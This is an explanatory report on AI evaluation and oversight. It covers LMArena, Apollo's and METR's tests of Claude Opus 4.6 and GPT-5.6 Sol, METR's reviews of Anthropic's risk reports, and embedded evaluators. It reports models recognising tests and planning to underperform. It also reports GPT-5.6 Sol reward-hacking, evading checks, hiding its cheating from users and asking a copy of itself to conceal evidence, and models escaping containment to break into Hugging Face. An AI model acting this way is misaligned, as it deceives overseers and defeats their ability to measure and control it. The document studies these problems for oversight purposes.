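LMArena became a company in April 2025, the month of the dispute with Meta, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). It had no commercial product then, but said it expected AI companies to want its evaluations. It raised $100 million in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026), and in September began selling developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its users.

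In January, LMArena (2026) announced another $150 million in funding and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. Its annualised revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026. In October, investors put in $200 million more at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*.

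Arena would now risk more by publicly criticising a large developer. According to The Next Web, its chief executive told TechCrunch that customers pay for what they use, so an angry customer could cut its spending immediately. Investors who value the company at $3.1 billion also expect its sales to grow. In April 2025, LMArena might have lost a future customer by criticising Meta, but it had no evaluation revenue to lose.

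On the other hand, Arena now has a written rule, so removing a mislabelled model would look less like a personal attack on the developer. Arena's closest competitor, Yupp, shut down in March 2026, so developers have no other ranking of the same kind to move to. And as with Vals AI, businesses pay for Arena's evaluations partly because they trust its public scores. Arena could probably still correct a ranking if outsiders had already noticed the problem, as they had with Maverick. The money is more likely to affect cases that only Arena and the developer know about, such as a suspicious pattern in private tests, where staying silent would not hurt Arena's reputation.

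The distinction between user preference and safety is also becoming less clear. Along with its October funding, Arena introduced a ranking for alignment, which covers problems like unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. Cadena 3 reports that OpenAI's models lead the preliminary results. Arena works with OpenAI, which doesn't mean this order is wrong, but a developer that gamed the new ranking would gain a reputation for safety as well as for pleasant conversation.

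## When the model spoils the test: Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol

In the Llama 4 dispute, Meta's staff chose which version of the model voters saw. In 2026, Apollo Research and METR each tested a model whose own behaviour made a test unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote that it was being tested, and Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much on programming tasks that its score depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating. METR published the results anyway but warned that none of the numbers was a robust measurement.

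### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo looks for signs that a model deceives or works against the people overseeing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo received an early version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no "egregious misalignment", but the model often wrote that it thought it was being tested. Apollo believed it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It expected these to take a long time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment at that stage.

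The public learned this from Anthropic, which printed the summary in its card and said Apollo had co-written and endorsed it. The summary ends by warning that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Without that warning, a reader could easily have taken the absence of egregious misalignment to mean that the model had passed.

Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a reasoning trace from an earlier model, Claude 3.7, that shows why good behaviour is hard to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. The model had read that a high score in biology would prevent its release, and it planned to give some wrong answers. It then reasoned that the exercise looked like a test of ethical behaviour, and it answered correctly. An evaluator who scored only the answers would have recorded honest work and missed the earlier plan to underperform.

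Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 often recognised tests without writing that it had, so Apollo could not have solved the problem by keeping only the runs in which the model didn't mention a test. Anthropic also ran tests while inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, but an outside evaluator would need access to the model's internals to do the same.

UK AISI spent three working days on an early version of the same model and did report findings, which Anthropic printed in the same card. UK AISI looked for attempts by the model to sabotage AI safety research and found none. Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test in 2.3% of interactions, against about 11% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. But when UK AISI showed it a real conversation and a simulated one and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the older models.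 UK AISI warned that the model might behave differently when it had a real opportunity for sabotage, or might wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it.

The 2.3% is hard to reconcile with the high levels Apollo observed. Apollo's scenarios may have been easier to recognise, or the two evaluators may have had different versions of the model. The summary contains neither a rate nor a description of the scenarios, so readers can't tell whether either explanation is right.

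Apollo sometimes reports results even when a model notices its tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Apollo assessed GPT-5.6 Sol and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in earlier models. In 16% of samples, Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI notes that the lower figure could mean either that Sol noticed the tests less often or that its awareness had become harder to detect.

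Apollo probably decided differently about Opus 4.6 partly because it had little time. Anthropic was already correcting the published card on 6 February, 13 days after Apollo first had access to the model. Apollo could not have designed and run a substantial set of new experiments before the release.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means how long a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for ten hours. The model may finish much faster.

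METR reported in June 2026 that it detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. Cheating here means reward hacking, in which the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task doesn't allow. NIST, the American standards agency, points out that cheating makes comparisons between models unfair, because a model that follows the instructions more faithfully can score lower.

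METR normally marks cheating attempts as failures. For Sol it also calculated what would happen under two other rules.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* equates the highest estimate, 270 hours, to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. The interval for the middle estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so the data put almost no useful upper limit on that estimate. Each interval covers only the statistical uncertainty under one rule. The choice of rule adds more uncertainty, and the estimates of 71 and 270 hours both fall outside the interval for the first.

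To see how this happens, suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of four lengths of task and cheats more often as the tasks get longer.

| Task length | Solved properly | Failed | Cheated | Success rate if cheating is failure | Success rate if cheating is left out | Success rate if cheating is success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 7 | 2 | 1 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
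| 16 hours | 3 | 3 | 4 | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 64 hours | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10% | 25% | 70% |

The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%. If cheating counts as failure, the rate drops from 70% at 4 hours to 30% at 16 hours, passing 50% at about 8 hours, one doubling from each. If the evaluator leaves out the runs with cheating, the horizon is 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate stays above 50% even on the longest tasks, so the horizon lies beyond them, where the evaluator has no data.

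Excluding the cheating also leaves only four attempts at the 64-hour tasks. If one of the three failures had been a success, the success rate on those tasks would have doubled to 50%. METR had a worse version of this problem, because discarding Sol's cheating attempts left it with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are meant to take a person 16 hours or more.

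None of the rules measures what Sol could have done without cheating. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model would not have solved the task properly, which may be wrong. When Anthropic rechecked Opus 4.6's results on a test of web research, it found 11 problems that the model had answered through unintended solutions. It removed the leaked answers and reran the problems, and the model still got 8 right. This shows that a model can cheat on a problem it is able to solve, though a result from a different model and test doesn't indicate how far METR's usual rule understates Sol's ability.

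The 11.3-hour figure could also be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success under all three rules. Anthropic, for example, had to correct its scores because its first detection method missed those 11 cases.

Counting the cheating as success had roughly doubled METR's estimate for GPT-5.4, but it multiplied the estimate for Sol by more than 20. NIST also describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common tests. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable models generally cheated more, so the problem may grow as models improve. In the title of their November METR update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure".

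In UK AISI's tests of hacking ability, however, Sol attempted to cheat less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5 (12% of samples versus 15%), according to the summary in OpenAI's card. METR warns that the wording of the task and the instructions around it can affect how much a model cheats.

### What METR still concluded

METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust, but it still assessed the risk. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Because its own test was inconclusive, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That is a reasonable use of the evidence, but the conclusion is less independent than one based on METR's own measurements.

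METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught misbehaviour inside the company and reported it to METR, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR thought this meant OpenAI would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR said it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

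This argument is strongest for a model that misbehaves clumsily. Catching obvious misconduct is weaker evidence that OpenAI would catch a model that hides it well, and UK AISI saw some signs of hiding. In a test that encouraged cheating, Sol sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it expected. It often downplayed or omitted its cheating when reporting to the user, even though it described the same strategies as cheating in its reasoning. METR partly concedes the point, saying that an ordinary pre-release test cannot establish whether models are only getting better at evading the monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

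### The terms on which METR published

METR's report begins with a note on METR's independence. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post because METR had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and had received sensitive information.

According to a footnote, METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not approve conclusions about safety or risk. METR says it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, or make any other change it considered problematic. It may have made changes it considered harmless, and readers have to trust its judgement about those.

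OpenAI's legal rights went further than the informal understanding. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public, but OpenAI had the right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. OpenAI could therefore have blocked an alarming conclusion about its internal monitoring, because METR's opinion of that monitoring relied on incidents that OpenAI had disclosed privately.

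A right like this makes favourable reports less convincing even when the developer behaves well. Suppose evaluators reach ten conclusions about a company's models, seven reassuring and three alarming, and the company blocks two of the alarming ones. The public then sees eight conclusions, seven of them reassuring. Readers who know about the right but not the blocked reports can't tell how much to discount what they see.

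There is no sign that OpenAI used its power to block conclusions here. It approved a report in which METR disclosed that power and said the new model had the highest cheating rate it had detected in a public model. METR nevertheless warned that its evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability". It considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive material, and it supports trying out evaluations informally before formal oversight is set up.

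OpenAI included its own summary of METR's report in the GPT-5.6 system card, with a link to the original. It explained that the high rate of cheating made the time horizon unreliable, but left out the approval terms and the three estimates, which ranged from 11 hours to more than 270. OpenAI also gave a fairly mild explanation for the cheating, saying it had trained the model to follow instructions better and to be more persistent.

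### Declining to conclude or publishing with limits

Neither case shows that the developer gamed the test. Apollo did not accuse Anthropic of teaching Opus 4.6 to recognise tests, and Anthropic published Apollo's reason for not giving an assessment. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning, which makes cheating easier to detect, and under its usual rule METR gave the model no credit when it detected cheating. Training for persistence may have made Sol more likely to cheat, but that would be a side effect and would not show that OpenAI arranged for a flattering result on METR's test.

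METR had more to publish than Apollo did, partly because cheating leaves evidence in a test's records. METR could identify the suspect attempts, count them in different ways and report how much the result changed. Apollo could not make a similar calculation, because its records showed how Opus 4.6 behaved when it suspected a test, and rescoring them could not show how it would have behaved without that suspicion.

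The main argument for declining is that people repeat a result and forget the warnings attached to it. Transformer, eWeek and The Decoder did keep the warning when they covered METR's report, and all three put the cheating or the scoring problem in the headline. But METR's warning was newsworthy in itself, because the estimates differed more than twentyfold. If Apollo had formally reported that it found no serious misalignment in a model that often noticed the tests, people could much more easily have left out that the model noticed them.

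Declining also has drawbacks. Other evaluators can't tell from Apollo's summary whether their own tests have the same weakness. Apollo's decision also didn't delay the release, and Anthropic went ahead with its own assessment and UK AISI's findings. If outside evaluators often run out of time and decline, a developer can release models that recognise tests without ever receiving an unfavourable outside report, even if it never planned to avoid one.

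Apollo was right not to give a verdict on so little evidence, but it could still have published how many tests it ran, what kind they were and how often the model recognised them as tests. Publishing these details would have added little risk of false reassurance and made the problem itself a finding, as METR did with the cheating.

With more realistic tests, the choice would come up less often. OpenAI replayed real past conversations, had Sol write the final reply, and found that the model hardly ever reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it. An outside evaluator would have trouble doing the same, because the conversations belong to the developer's users and only the developer has them on record.

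## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Since October 2025, METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. METR's *Updates* page lists five of these reviews in just over a year, so the public can see how Anthropic treated METR after METR criticised it. As in the outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss, METR mostly checks the developer's own evidence.

### A pilot that relied on good faith

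Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for duties that Anthropic might later have under its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published it on 28 October 2025 with two reviews, one by other Anthropic staff and one by METR.

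METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts with METR, so METR could see what the public version left out. Anthropic also gave METR other private evidence, some in writing and some in conversation.

METR said that it had to take many of Anthropic's claims on trust, and that METR's own review practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. For example, a reviewer who could not search the logs would be unlikely to find an incident of misbehaviour that a company had left out of its count.

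METR expected verification to become more important over time. Even so, it thought the pilot was much closer to the rigorous, transparent scrutiny it wanted for developers' claims, and it said outsiders should also do their own risk assessments.

### The survey behind the February 2026 report

The next dispute was about whether AI could automate research. If a model could do the work of AI researchers, a developer might reach dangerous capabilities faster than it could prepare for them. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low.

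Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so the risk was low elsewhere too. Models had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

In May, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Many of the reasons concern the survey, which METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines in detail. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. People who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 would have given the same answer as people who put it at 45%,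 so even 16 such answers could not show that the chance was very low.

METR also thought the wording might have encouraged low answers. The title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety framework that calls for stricter safeguards, and the introduction said staff's answers would help rule ASL-4 in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR warned that staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR saw no sign of strong pressure here, but it had only Anthropic's summaries of the conversations.

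Following up with only one group can also bias a survey, even if nobody is pressured. Suppose two people gave answers that were too high and two others gave answers that were too low. If the company rechecks only the high answers, it corrects the first two mistakes and keeps the two that make the model look less capable.

METR's earlier experiments on how much AI helps programmers made it doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical that staff who had spent little time with a model could estimate the most it could do. It considered the small sample a lesser problem.

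METR had two objections to the argument that would have remained even with a larger and better survey. First, Anthropic had ruled out only full automation, but AI could speed up research enormously without it. For example, models might do all the programming, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction. Second, Anthropic had not explained why automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in, say, biology. METR thought it probably would, but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing the fields.

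Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR had run its own tests of the model, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also shared more evidence privately, which METR found useful but not sufficient. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

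Much of the evidence that persuaded METR appeared after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. METR's agreement in May is therefore evidence that Anthropic was right about the model, but not that Anthropic had good enough grounds in February. A more dangerous model would have done harm during the months of public use that reassured METR.

### Why there are two versions

METR updated its May review mainly because of one person's answer. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five people it followed up with had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought an accurate summary would say that one participant did not directly answer and that the other 15, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

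In the original version, METR reviews Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April and counts the misreported answer as a significant issue. In the updated version, METR assumes that Anthropic will correct the summary, so it drops this issue and a minor one and has no remaining complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence. Both versions include the main objections to the survey and the argument. METR published both on 8 May and recommended that readers use the original.

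METR had similarly reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March. It published one review of the version dated 11 February and another of a revised draft it had received on 3 March (METR, 2026).

Publishing both versions keeps the developer's mistake on record. If METR had published only the updated review in May, Anthropic could have moved from a significant issue to a clean rating by promising a correction, and readers would have found the mistake only in an appendix. But an updated review gives a developer credit for changes it hasn't yet made. METR said it would publish a further update if changes in the revised report materially affected its opinion.

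The review took nine weeks, which is slow for a field where new models appear every few months. METR officially started on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and shared a draft on 14 April. By the time it published the review, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

### Anthropic's power to block the review

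Under a mutual non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could review METR's text before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. METR could tell readers about any removals, but Anthropic made none. Anthropic also had a general right to veto the whole review, because the two were still trying out the process. OpenAI's right over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol was narrower, covering only conclusions that depended on non-public information.

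However, Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. This discourages the developer from vetoing the review, because people who know about it can ask why it never appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to let developers redact information but not veto a review.

Later in May, METR published its industry-wide *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* under terms that gave the developers less control. According to METR, the participating companies had no right to approve the publication. METR called this a meaningful improvement but added that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

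### Eleven weeks inside the company's data

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not. By then, however, METR was working on a review at Anthropic's invitation.

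From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It made its own assessment, of the kind it had called for after the pilot, as well as checking Anthropic's argument. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study, and that they held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. They also saw internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR had free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

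METR published its findings on 5 November. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's broader judgement is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also reflects doubts about what the index measures. Bot Mutiny also gives results from some alternative calculations.

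| What the figure describes | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth when the calculation includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, from the system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
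| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because an individual's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company. For example, if researchers spent half their time on work AI can do 12 times as fast, and the other half waiting for experiments AI can't shorten, they would finish a project only about 1.8 times as fast.

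METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration, but considered this very uncertain. METR said its estimate of the acceleration might be too high, because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. It added that the estimate might be too low if some growth rates had risen again very recently.

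### What the public version of the August report left out

METR published a separate review of the August report's section on automated research on the same day. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

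METR could judge this because it had also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall effect might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

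The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but a reader would take "not yet" to mean that Anthropic was comfortably below a doubling, when the company thought it might have passed one. Readers of the public report alone could not have discovered this. It is the clearest example in these reviews of an outside evaluator using private access to correct the impression a developer had given.

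### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens by explaining that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

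Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, accepted in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially damaging and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

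This is a reasonable argument for hiding a training method that a competitor could copy, but a weaker one for hiding how large an effect was or how certain anyone was about it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of acceleration. Even a number might help a competitor decide what to work on, but readers can't judge how often that was the reason for a redaction. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, so it had commercial reasons to care about what appeared in the report.

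METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which makes them less likely to be misled.

But they can't fill those gaps themselves. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have read the same evidence differently. METR concluded that the report does not achieve transparency about evidence, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

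The redactions matter most for METR's claims about the future. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. This is one of its most worrying findings, because the acceleration could continue. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR said its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information, so the conclusion depends heavily on details that outsiders can't see.

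### Criticism and continued access

METR kept its access after criticising Anthropic in May. Three months later, it began an assessment with what it called "unprecedented access to internal data". It also tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September. In an essay that month calling for the industry to slow down, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as a suitable organisation to place evaluators inside AI companies. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry that an evaluator must flatter a developer to be invited back.

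METR also had no fee to lose, so the sequence is weak evidence of how a paid evaluator would behave. In both May and November, METR rejected part of Anthropic's reasoning or presentation but agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models under review was low or very low. Nobody has yet seen how Anthropic would respond if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

The main finding in November was not clearly bad for Anthropic either. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and Amodei had already cited the growing role of AI in AI research as a reason to slow down. Investors might also welcome faster progress. METR was also able to publish a more awkward finding, that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration.

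METR was better able to detect gaming in November than in the pilot a year earlier, because it could compare internal data with interviews and with the company's private report. But Anthropic still supplied the data and decided how much of it the public could see. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish, within weeks, its own analysis of how fast it was progressing. That would give readers a second account to compare with METR's, though both would rely on Anthropic's data.

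## Evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months, with access to some internal systems. The evaluator can study how the company trains and uses a model, as well as how the model performs on tests. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies on terms close to an employee's. By December, Anthropic had agreed to pay a consulting firm to do this work, and OpenAI was arguing in public with one of its evaluators about how much that evaluator could see.

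### The promises of September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI developers. According to CNBC (2026), OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to investigate, and METR took no payment. Mother Jones reports that the investigators had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

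In his 12 September essay calling for a slowdown, Dario Amodei pledged to embed evaluators at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems too.

Neither phrase is a legal term, but Anthropic described what it meant in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Evaluators with access comparable to an employee's could observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff. They could then check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. This is a demanding standard for judging the contracts that followed, because an evaluator can't learn whether a company keeps its promises by examining a model.

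### Anthropic pays Accenture

Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing models' safeguards and testing the models for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. That figure doesn't show how much Anthropic will pay for any one evaluation.

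Anthropic said that it would directly pay Accenture, the firm that would evaluate it, because the work was important and urgent. In the same announcement, it said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Stanciuc (2026) drew attention to this contradiction in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

Anthropic's practical argument is fairly strong. A common fund needs an administrator and agreed rules, and a company that waited for both would have no embedded evaluators in the meantime. Accenture can also supply staff, which the nonprofits are short of. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. Kevin Werbach, who studies AI accountability at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now."

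But Accenture has other business with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) had said nine months earlier that the two companies were forming a joint business group to help large firms adopt Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. Suppose Faculty found that Claude often hides its mistakes during long tasks. If Faculty published this, Accenture could lose the evaluation contract, and its own clients would have a reason to cancel their Claude projects. A pooled fund would remove the risk to the contract, but not the risk of losing client projects. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking for evaluators with no other significant business with the developers, and Accenture seems unlikely to meet that condition.

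Accenture also has many clients outside AI, so it depends less on Anthropic than a small evaluator would. The partnership is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Accenture plans to work with other developers, and Anthropic expects developers to use several evaluators at once.

Anthropic was also in talks with METR and other nonprofits, which planned to use their own money to try out parts of embedded evaluation. If paid and unpaid evaluators eventually examine the same models, readers could compare their reports. A consistent difference might have other causes, such as different methods, but it would be some of the first direct evidence of whether payment affects what evaluators report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* notes that critics, including the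 former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence despite its self-funding, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees while it was still negotiating with its evaluators. A spokesperson told CNBC they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account. It said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and was still committed to embedding them.

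Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. thezvi reports that all three dismissed researchers were closely involved with that investigation. Balesni wrote that in his last week he had watched evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised much more, and said nobody had a good answer.

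OpenAI's reason and the researchers' belief could both be true. An employee who gives an evaluator a useful document may also be breaking a rule about confidential information. The public doesn't know what information the three handled, whether the evaluators had permission to see it, or whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who mishandled the same information in another way. There is also no public evidence that OpenAI was trying to suppress a particular finding.

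The dismissals could make evaluations harder, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Employees who don't know exactly why a colleague was dismissed have a reason to avoid evaluators altogether, even in conversations that the company permits. Embedded evaluators need those conversations because staff can tell them about problems the evaluators hadn't thought to look for.

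### What OpenAI agreed with each evaluator

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models. Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Length | Payment | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
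| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months | Apollo generally charges market value | Employees OpenAI authorises | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not specified | METR refuses payment from AI companies | Not specified | Findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Researchers OpenAI approves | Findings on released models only, subject to redaction |
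| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Not specified | Not specified | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Some findings as the work proceeds |

Reinforcement learning, which METR is examining, is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its responses.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the financial terms. Transluce and its staff accept no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and a temporary workspace. METR's ban on accepting money from AI companies applies here too. Apollo normally charges, so OpenAI is probably paying Apollo.

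Goodfire's role is closest to that of a contractor. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI described its own researchers as the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work, and they will use the findings to debug and improve models. This could make the models safer, but it also means Goodfire will be helping to build the product it assesses. That is similar to checking one's own work, which the SEC tells accountants to avoid.

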